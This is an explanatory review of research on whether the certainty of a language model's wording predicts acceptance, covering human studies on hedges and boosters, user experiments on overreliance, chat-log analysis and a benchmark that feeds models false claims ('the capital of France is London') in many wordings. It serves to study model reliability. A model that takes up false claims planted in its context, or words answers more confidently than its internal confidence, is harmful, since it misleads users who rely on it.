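# Whether the verbal certainty of a language model's output predicts whether other models or people comply with it

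## What is verbal certainty, and what counts as complying with it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, word their answers with more or less certainty. The same model may write "might be" in one reply and "definitely" in the next. The receiver of a reply can be a person deciding whether to look the answer up, a second model in a discussion, or a grader model, which decides whether an answer is good. Whether the wording predicts the receiver's reaction matters most when the answer is wrong. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from short excerpts. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

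### One claim, four wordings

Suppose someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model could reply in any of these ways:

- "It might have opened in 1932."
- "It opened in 1932."
- "It definitely opened in 1932."
- "It opened in 1932. I am 80% confident."

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the commitment to a claim, such as "might", and a booster is one that strengthens it, such as "definitely". A sentence with neither is a plain statement. A stated confidence is a number or fixed category in which the model reports how sure it is, such as a percentage.

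The same internal state could produce any of the four sentences. A common way to estimate that state is to ask the model the question repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sample 20 more answers and subtract from 1 the share that contradicts the original. If 4 of the 20 give some other year, the model's internal confidence in 1932 is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, whichever of the four sentences it printed. Other methods calculate internal confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the word fragments of its answer.

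Verbal certainty is how sure a text sounds to its reader from the wording alone. Yona and her co-authors call this "decisiveness" and define it as the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, judging only from the response. It therefore depends on the reader as well as the words, and readers differ. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. So any single score for a phrase is an average over readers and settings, which can hide wide variation.

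Plain statements fall toward the certain end of this scale, because a reader who sees "It opened in 1932" without a hedge or booster will usually assume the writer is sure. An experiment that compares hedged statements with plain ones therefore covers a large part of the scale, while one that compares plain statements with boosted ones may cover very little. A result from one kind of experiment may not hold for the other.

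Internal confidence is also separate from correctness. The bridge did open in 1932, but if the model had answered "1923" in 16 of 20 answers, its internal confidence would still have been 0.8. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such confident errors "honest mistakes". Better wording cannot remove them, because the wording already matches the model's internal confidence.

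*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's internal certainty, which is hidden from users, from the external certainty expressed in its words, which is all users have to rely on. The two can differ widely. *MetaFaith* (2025) reproduces an answer from GPT-4o-mini with a decisiveness of 1.0 but an internal confidence of only 0.40.

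Linguistic calibration is the match, across a whole set of answers, between how certain they sound and how often they are right. A model that began every reply with "probably" would be well calibrated if it were right about as often as readers take "probably" to mean, but the word would not help readers tell its right replies from its wrong ones.

People sometimes hedge out of politeness rather than doubt. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is often a way of telling someone that they have. Models trained on human text show something similar. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions, varying only the social setting. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when playing a citizen addressing a monarch, but did so much less consistently in a neutral setting.

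Directive force is also easy to mistake for verbal certainty. It is how strongly a text directs the receiver to act, through words such as "must", "should" or "consider". "This mushroom is possibly poisonous, so you must not eat it" has low certainty about the fact but high directive force. The reverse is true of "This mushroom is definitely edible, and you could consider frying it".

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which respondents decided whether to call the police, with help from an AI system that either recommended an action or only flagged a risk of violence. Respondents followed a biased system's recommendations, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk. A recommendation names an action while a flag leaves the reader to work one out, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of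 tone. It does show that people can respond very differently to two outputs even when neither sounds more certain of the facts.

### Measuring compliance

Researchers who ask whether a receiver "went along" with an output count several different things.

- The agreement rate is the share of all outputs whose answer the receiver endorses or gives as its own.
- The switch rate covers only the cases where the receiver had first answered differently, and is the share of those in which it moves to the output's answer.
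- The choice rate is the share of receivers who pick the option that the output recommends.
- The execution rate is the share of instructions that the receiver carries out.

Agreement and switching are forms of acceptance, in which the receiver adopts a claim. Compliance includes acceptance as well as choices and actions. Overreliance is acceptance of wrong outputs, so its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the receiver accepts.

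Agreement rates and switch rates can differ widely because they have different denominators. Suppose a receiver answers 100 questions and would have given the model's answer to 70 of them unaided. On the other 30, it switches to the model's answer 6 times after reading the output. The agreement rate is 76% (76 of 100), but the switch rate is 20% (6 of 30). The agreement rate alone mostly measures answers the receiver would have given anyway. Choice rates have a similar weakness, since some receivers would have picked the recommended option without the recommendation.

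For numerical answers a finer measure is available, the weight of advice, which Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, use as their gauge of persuasion:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised that the answer is 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it fully scores 1.

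Many experimenters instead ask people how credible or trustworthy they found the source. These ratings are a poor substitute for measuring compliance, because people can give an adviser a low rating and still move toward the advice. In the two experiments by Sah and her co-authors, ratings of an adviser's credibility correlated with the weight of advice at only 0.44 and 0.20.

### Three senses of "predicts"

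This section uses C for the verbal certainty of an output, X for its content (the claim, the reasons, the difficulty of the question) and Y for whether the receiver complies. "C predicts Y" can mean that C correlates with Y, that C affects Y, or that knowing C improves forecasts of Y.

In the correlational sense, C predicts Y if the probability of Y rises with C across many outputs that models write naturally. In the causal sense, C predicts Y if compliance goes up when an experimenter changes "might have opened" to "definitely opened" and keeps the claim and everything else fixed. In the forecasting sense, C predicts Y if someone who already knows X can guess Y better after also learning C, meaning that P(Y | X, C) differs from P(Y | X).

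Any of these can hold without the others. For example, models might sound more certain on easy questions, and receivers might accept those answers because they already know them. Certainty would then correlate with compliance without causing it. Sah and colleagues raise this problem about earlier research on human advisers, where confidence and accuracy often rose together, so following the confident adviser may have been sensible. They therefore set their advisers' confidence independently of accuracy.

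Conversely, verbal certainty can fail to predict compliance even if receivers would react strongly to a hedge, because wording that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Under an ordinary question prompt, none of the GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 expressed any uncertainty.

In the forecasting sense, whether verbal certainty predicts compliance depends on how much of X the forecaster has recorded. If nobody noted how hard each question was, verbal certainty may improve the forecast only because it correlates with difficulty. If the content fully determines the wording, C adds nothing for a forecaster who knows X, even if rewording the output would change what receivers do.

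A correlation between verbal certainty and compliance is enough for flagging risky outputs, but someone who plans to make a model hedge more, hoping that users will check more, needs to know whether certainty causes compliance. Even if it does, a receiver who acts less often on "might" than on "definitely" may just be reading correctly, because a hedged claim is also a weaker claim.

### What people do with each other's confidence

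Psychologists studied these questions among people long before chatbots. The best-known idea is the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) put it forward in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* after three experiments with college students. The students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of a series of stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both called the same number of stocks correctly, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's own account, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

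*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure witness's. In the first experiment, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either "absolutely sure" or openly uncertain, and either did or did not make a visible mistake about when a thief had left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. A second experiment with 103 participants found the same reversal.

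Both sets of results come from small samples of people judging witnesses on paper, but the explanation MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney offered in 2008 fits them. They proposed that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how a speaker's confidence relates to the speaker's accuracy, and then judge the speaker by how well the two match.

The effect of an adviser's confidence may depend heavily on whether the listener learns how accurate the adviser is. Sah and her co-authors tested this with 377 participants, who guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of an adviser. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. Participants who got no feedback on the adviser's accuracy moved their guesses 93% of the way toward the confident advisers' estimates and 60% of the way toward the unconfident ones', regardless of the advisers' accuracy. When feedback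 was free, how far participants moved depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect. The confident but inaccurate adviser also got the lowest credibility ratings.

When feedback cost a lottery ticket, the confident adviser was again more persuasive, at 0.77 against 0.54 for the unsure one. Participants bought feedback on an average of 0.63 of the five photographs when the adviser sounded sure, and 1.58 when the adviser sounded unsure. So confidence also discouraged the checking that would have exposed it as unwarranted. A person who asks a chatbot something they cannot easily verify is probably more like the participants without free feedback than those with it.

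These numbers may not carry over to hedges and boosters, because the advisers stated their confidence as percentages, and Price and Stone's advisers likewise gave judgements of likelihood. The heuristic may not be universal either. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain.

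Research on the words themselves began with speech in court, where the anthropologist William O'Barr found that lower-status speakers used more hedges, fillers and hesitations. Later experiments found that this "powerless language" tends to reduce persuasion, but most varied all its features together. Those that isolated hedges had conflicting results. In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger attribute the conflict to treating all hedges alike. An earlier experiment, for instance, had compared a message containing six different hedges with one containing none.

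They varied the hedge instead. In one of their experiments, 111 people chose between two articles after reading a comment from a supposed earlier participant, who praised the article that took longer to read. The choice rates were:

| Comment | Chose the praised article |
|---|---|
| "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |

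The gap between "believe" and "guess" is far too large to be due to chance. The tie between "believe" and the plain statement is weaker evidence of equal effect than it seems, because with about 37 people per condition the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 points. Everyone read some praise, so we can't tell from this experiment whether "I guess" put people off the article or just failed to attract them to it.

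A companion experiment changed whose view the hedge expressed. With "Looks to me like this will be a great article", 63% chose the praised article, against 44% with "Looks like this will be a great article" and 68% with the plain statement. The difference between the two hedges was not statistically significant, but the same pattern was clear in a later experiment in which 400 people rated products instead of choosing articles. Oba and Berger argue that "to me" attaches the speaker to the claim and so makes the speaker sound more confident. In their data, the speaker's perceived confidence statistically accounted for the effects of both kinds of change. Counting hedges would not capture these differences, because "I believe" and "I guess" each add one hedge to the sentence but had very different effects on choice.

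The effect of confident wording also depends on the speaker's credibility. Oba and Berger asked 527 people to imagine buying a used car. Someone told them the car was in good shape, using either "almost certainly" or "it feels like". The surer wording was more persuasive when it came from a trusted mechanic (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). It made no difference when it came from someone who knew little about cars (3.64 against 3.68), although listeners still noticed that the speaker sounded surer.

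## Do people accept a model's answer more often when it sounds certain?

People usually accept a model's answer more often when it sounds certain, but the difference is often small, and they still accept most hedged answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *I’m Not Sure, But…*. Their 404 participants, all US-based workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web themselves.

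Some participants saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everything after the opening words stayed the same. The hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

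| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedge on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedge on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9 points, both statistically significant differences. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant.

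People who didn't see the AI's answer still reached it 58.4% of the time (top row). Seeing plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and putting first-person hedges on half of them reduced that increase by 6.1 points, or about a quarter. The group without AI was the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time. About 93% of that group's answers drew on participants' own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain answers.

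Kim and colleagues found that impersonal hedges clearly reduced agreement. Within the group that saw them, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the fall from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, but they did differ in their willingness to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones.

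### Right and wrong answers

A hedge might make people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, or it might reduce acceptance of wrong answers in particular, which is what a designer would want. Kim and colleagues looked at this in an exploratory analysis they had not pre-registered. The table restates their estimates as acceptance rates, where accepting means giving the same final answer as the AI.

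| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer reached unaided) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain-only group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92–93% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by about 12 points and of wrong answers by about 15, so the effect was similar whether or not the answer was right. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by only 3 or 4 points and of wrong answers by about 8.

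The first-person group also accepted fewer *unhedged* wrong answers than the plain-only group (56% against 67%), without accepting fewer right ones. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" in some answers makes people more careful with all of a system's answers, while "It's not clear" only affects the answer it is attached to. This is speculative because nobody predicted the pattern, and the estimates come from separately fitted statistical models based on four questions with right answers and four with wrong ones.

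The randomly placed hedges most likely led people to reject wrong answers in particular by prompting them to check. Hedges appeared just as often on right answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but a web search will tend to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. First-person participants reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and 13 people in the two hedged groups wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to search. However, recorded clicks on the links inside the answers did not rise significantly in the first-person group, so the evidence for extra checking is largely self-reported.

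Even with this checking, hedging an answer barely changed accuracy on that question. Participants in the first-person group were right 75.7% of the time when the answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not. In the impersonal group, the figures were 70.3% and 69.4%, and neither group's difference was significant. The 9-point gain in accuracy appears only in the comparison between the whole first-person group and the plain-only group.

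In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park measured more directly whether people check a model's answers, though their pilot had only six participants. The participants answered quiz questions using a custom version of ChatGPT and could not search elsewhere. Half the answers included "I'm not sure", and every answer had a citation that either supported it or led to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones.

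The effect on acceptance was much weaker. The hedge lowered adoption of the answer from 63.3% to 56.7% when the citation matched and from 60% to 50% when it didn't. Each condition had 60 trials, so these drops amount to 4 and 6 adoptions. Sohn and colleagues interpret this two-trial difference as an interaction, in which hedges mainly reduce adoption of badly sourced answers, but they report no significance tests.

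The pilot's adoption rates are also hard to reconcile. When participants opened an answer's source, they adopted about 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with a mismatched one. Combined with the overall rates, this implies that when they did *not* open the source, they adopted nearly every answer with a mismatched citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one. The rates should not differ so much among people who hadn't read the source. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues divide their results by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was right, so the pilot can't show whether hedging affected the adoption of right and wrong answers equally.

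Showing a model's uncertainty does not always lead people to check its answers more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares displays of uncertainty for individual tokens (the word fragments that make up an answer), for relations within the answer, and for the output as a whole. Token-level displays increased agreement with the AI without making people better at detecting its errors. Relation-level displays reduced link clicking and web searches but did not change agreement. The paper suggests that people rely on the uncertainty information instead of verifying the answer themselves.

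These displays differ from hedged wording, so the results may not transfer. They could, though, because a hedge on one part of an answer implies that the writer is sure of the rest, and a reader may then accept the rest too easily.

### Doubting an answer and giving it anyway

People can find a model's answer less believable and still give it as their own answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

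In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models produced by default. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and they were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a participant would assign the higher probability to the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

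The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and its wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Each step up in certainty raised people's belief in the answer. For both multiple-choice and trivia questions, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected belief as if it didn't.

Most of these explanations differed in content as well as wording, though. Steyvers and his co-authors had told the models to mention that they were unsure, and the explanations often included reasons for doubt too. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version included both a hedge and a bad argument against the answer, which was that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. The shortest versions avoided this problem because they gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, as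 in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

At the same stated level of certainty, people believed an answer most when it came with a long explanation, less when the explanation was short, and least when there was none. The extra words raised belief much as a booster would. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of certainty.

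Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the cases in which a low-confidence answer happened to carry "not sure", a high-confidence answer "sure", and so on. In these cases, people's beliefs about the models' accuracy were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

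On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and the matched wording made no difference to their accuracy. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

A hedge can lower someone's confidence in a model's answer without changing whether they accept it. On a question with four options, a hedge might lower their belief in answer A from 80% to 40%. If they have no idea about the other three, each gets 20%, and A is still the best choice. On a yes-or-no question, such as those Kim and colleagues used, a belief of 40% would be reason enough to switch. Their participants could also search the web, whereas most of Steyvers's lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model.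 I expect hedges to change acceptance mainly where people have a decent alternative to the model's answer or an easy way to find one.

Belief in an answer is therefore weak evidence that people accept it, just as ratings of a human adviser's credibility were. People may also rely on a system simply to save time or effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). Steyvers and colleagues showed that hedges lower belief in both right and wrong answers, and that well-placed hedges help people's belief distinguish between the two, but not that hedges stop people from giving wrong answers.

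Trust also doesn't always rise with certainty. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, found that people making decisions with a model's help trusted it most and performed best when it expressed medium uncertainty. This resembles the earlier finding that reflective people may see a moderately confident adviser as the greater expert. The result also suggests that an experiment with only two levels of certainty could miss the peak, or find opposite effects depending on which two levels it compares. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but found no difference in how trustworthy people judged it to be.

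### Boosters and missed errors

Adding boosters (words that express certainty) to an explanation may change how carefully people read it without much changing their agreement with its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning.

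Park and colleagues left some of the reasoning sound and planted one of three errors in the rest: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also set the tone at random, independently of the error, by swapping words. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" or "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" or "without doubt". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

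| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, and this effect was statistically significant. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

Participants may have reported fewer errors partly because a confident tone made them less ready to report any error, real or imagined, and not just less vigilant. They reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. The average, about 58%, is well above every figure in the tone table, so the tone figures seem to include sound explanations too. Participants reported errors in about 15% of sound explanations, so part of the fall could be a fall in false alarms.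 Still, Park and colleagues found the largest effect of tone on missing steps, which are real errors and the hardest to notice.

People missed more errors without agreeing more, but the expected rise in agreement was too small for the experiment to detect. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 on a seven-point scale, and those who caught it at 3.30. If missing an error caused that entire 0.78-point gap, a 10-percentage-point fall in detection would raise average agreement by only 0.08 points. The margin of error on each average is about 0.2 points.

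Two features of the design also made tone less likely to affect agreement. Participants had to say whether there was an error before they rated the verdict, which may have made even readers of the confident version stop and think. And most people have their own opinion about whether a behaviour is acceptable, but not about an obscure medical fact. The null result is good evidence that tone has no large effect on moral agreement, but weaker evidence about factual questions that readers can't answer alone.

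People may rely less on an answer with a booster, such as "I'm absolutely certain it's", than on a plain statement, such as "The answer is". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports this pattern and cites *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) for the same result. Perhaps the booster makes people consider that the answer could be wrong. Replacing boosters with plain statements therefore won't necessarily make a model's users more careful.

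### The same hedge in different languages

Rathi and his co-authors borrowed the *Rel-A.I.* task to find out whether the effect of sounding certain depends on the language. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages. With each question they saw only the opening words of a model's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

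This task isolates the effect of wording more completely than the other experiments do, because participants had no answer to judge. But it can only measure a general willingness to rely on certain-sounding text, since participants could not reject an answer that looked wrong.

When a model's answer opened with a strong booster, a phrase expressing high certainty, people chose to rely on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese participants also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. The same people read both languages, so a difference between Japanese and English speakers can't explain this. Rathi and colleagues attribute it to linguistic norms, because Japanese speakers hedge more by default and a hedge is therefore weaker evidence of how sure the speaker is.

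Models reproduce some of these norms. When prompted to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty, GPT-4o produced weak ones in 59% of its Japanese responses, while 96% of its English expressions were moderate or strong. The extra hedging may do little to protect Japanese users, because they discount the hedges.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = P(reader relies | strong wording) × P(answer wrong | strong wording)

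For GPT-4o in English, this is 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5%. In Japanese, it is 0.789 × 0.149, or about 11.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the Japanese figure is 55%, mainly because 70% of its strongly worded answers were wrong.

These risks were calculated by multiplying error rates from multiple-choice exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia. Nobody observed people accepting wrong answers at these rates. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a strongly worded answer when it is wrong as when it is right. That holds when they see only the opening words, but a reader who sees the whole answer might notice a mistake. The comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, and it means that a hedge tested on English speakers may not work in other languages.

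### What real conversations can show

Experiments give people questions they didn't choose, often with answers from a system that is wrong half the time. Records of ordinary chatbot use avoid both problems. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed conversations that users had made public (ShareChat) and ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to have collected (WildChat). They paired each chatbot reply with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

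A language model sorted the users' messages into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") and accepting. A message counted as accepting if it carried on without a visible question or objection. By this definition, users accepted 71% of the replies. Biswas and Lin then used lists of words and phrases to detect hedges and boosters in the chatbot's replies, and compared what users did next. They adjusted for the opening topic, reply length, model and several other factors.

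Users checked replies slightly more often when they contained a hedge. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as for replies without one (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14), so users who would otherwise check 10 replies for every 100 they accept would check 11. Challenges rose by a factor of 1.04. Boosters had no clear association with checking, but users challenged replies containing them slightly more often, by a factor of 1.08. If certain wording simply made people more accepting, challenges should have become rarer.

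The direction of the association also varied with the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedging was associated with more checking (1.08) but less challenging (0.86). A person fixing a computer may respond to "this might be the driver" with a follow-up question, and may find less to object to than in a flat statement that the driver is at fault.

None of these figures isolates the effect of wording, because difficult questions may lead to both more hedging and more checking. The opposite bias is also possible if users who know a subject well ask questions that models answer confidently, and then correct the models' mistakes. Adjusting for topic and length removes only part of the bias, because questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty.

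"Accepting" is also a much looser category here than in the experiments. It includes users who looked up the answer without saying so, found it correct and moved on to the next question, as well as those who believed it immediately. The analysis needs a next message, so it leaves out users who distrusted the answer and closed the window. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but those rates don't measure how many checks and challenges the classifier missed. We also can't tell from the records which of the chatbot's answers were right, so we can't use them to test whether hedges lead users to reject wrong answers in particular.

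Conversation records are better suited to testing whether someone who sees only the wording could predict what the user will do next. Biswas and Lin tested this on conversations they had held back, using hedges, boosters, links, disclaimers and other features of the reply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these forecasts scored 0.551. Forecasts from the opening topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, which is also poor but better than any forecast based on how the reply was written.

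## Does a single model accept a claim more often when it is worded with certainty?

Models accept a claim less often when it contains a hedge. There is much weaker evidence that they accept it more often when it contains a booster than when it is stated plainly. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of wording in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* using EoBench, a benchmark that presents false claims in many wordings and measures whether a model accepts them.

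The researchers took 3,462 facts from an existing set of trivia questions and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind. For example, the capital of France became London. They then used templates to turn each false fact into 19 types of sentence, for a total of 65,778 sentences. Two types differ from a plain statement mainly in verbal certainty: "The capital of France might be London" and "The capital of France is definitely London". The others change the grammar (a question, a command, a supposition), the source of the claim ("I've heard that...") or the tone (formal, poetic, sarcastic).

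### The context-following rate

After each sentence, Du and colleagues asked the model whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. Answering "Yes" to London and "No" to Paris counts as accepting the false claim. The reverse counts as keeping to its own knowledge, and any other pair of answers counts as neither. Both questions are needed because some models tend to answer "No" to any question.

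The researchers also asked both questions without the false sentence, and kept only the facts that the model got right both times. Otherwise, a model that already had a fact wrong would seem to have been persuaded by the sentence. Even the three best-informed models each kept only roughly half of the sentences, or over 30,000. Du and colleagues left out two of the 18 models because they knew so few of the facts, so the results cover 16.

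Their measure is the context-following rate:

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

C is the number of cases in which the model accepts the false claim, and M is the number in which it answers from memory instead.

Suppose a model knows 500 of the facts (these figures are invented). After the "might" sentences, it accepts 90 false claims, sticks to its memory 360 times and contradicts itself 50 times, so its context-following rate is 90 / (90 + 360), or 20%. After the "definitely" sentences, it accepts 120, sticks to its memory 180 times and contradicts itself 200 times, so the rate is 120 / (120 + 180), or 40%. The rate doubles, but the share of all 500 claims that the model accepts rises only from 18% to 24%. The context-following rate is close to a switch rate, since the model starts out disagreeing with every claim, but it excludes cases in which a sentence only confuses the model.

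### Hedges rank low, boosters don't rank high

To find which wordings persuade models most consistently, Du and colleagues ranked the 19 types for each model, averaged each type's ranks over all 16 models, and compared the averages with what random shuffling would produce.

| Average rank | Types of sentence |
|---|---|
| Significantly above chance | Child-directed, imperative ("Remember that..."), formal, appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook..."), supposition ("Suppose..."), emotional appeal |
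| Not distinguishable from chance | Strong certainty ("definitely"), plain statement, hearsay, presupposition, conditional ("If Berlin is..., then..."), informal, sarcastic, social media, poetic |
| Significantly below chance | Weak certainty ("might"), report of someone's belief ("My brother believes..."), question ("Isn't London...?"), counterfactual |

Sentences with the hedge were among the less persuasive types, while those with the booster ranked somewhere in the middle, as did plain statements. This is roughly what one would expect if models, like human readers, already treat a plain statement as confident.

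A booster could still have some effect. The test compares "definitely" with a random order of all 19 types, not with the plain statement, so it can stand out only by ranking above many unrelated types. Ranks also don't measure the size of an effect. "Might" could rank equally low across models whether it lowered acceptance by two points in every model or by thirty. The 16 models come from only three families, so they are less independent than 16 unrelated models would be.

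The ranking partly reflects what the sentences mean rather than how persuasive they are. A model could accept that the capital of France *might* be London and still answer "No" when asked whether it *is*. The counterfactual ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be...") doesn't claim that London is the capital. At the other end of the ranking, a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers "Yes" is probably answering as if the supposition were true, but the context-following rate counts this as acceptance.

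The high rank of imperatives is also hard to interpret. "Remember that London is the capital of France" is a command, but the word "remember" also presupposes that the claim is true. Either feature could explain why models accept the claim.

### Larger models and trained assistants

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models accepted fewer false claims. The smallest Gemma assistant, with one billion parameters, accepted almost all of them. Qwen's assistants of every size followed the context at high rates, except when the sentence mentioned a source.

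Wording seems to matter more in some of the larger models. Among the Gemma models and the Qwen assistants, the differences between the four groups of wording (grammar, source, certainty and tone) tended to grow with model size. This may be partly because wording can make little difference to a model that accepts nearly everything. The pattern was less clear in Llama.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually lowered acceptance or left it about the same. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose assistant version accepted false claims about 18 percentage points more often than the untuned version. In three of the models with the largest reductions, acceptance fell most for sentences that express certainty or uncertainty. That comparison pools "might" with "definitely", so it doesn't show whether acceptance fell more for hedged claims or for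 confident ones. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning lowers acceptance because it teaches models to attend more closely to instructions in the prompt. This explanation is not very convincing, because closer attention to the prompt could just as easily make a model accept the claims in it.

The largest model in the study has about 30 billion parameters, and much more capable models are now in use. The trend with size suggests they would accept fewer of these claims, but the experiment does not show whether hedging a claim would still affect whether they accept it.

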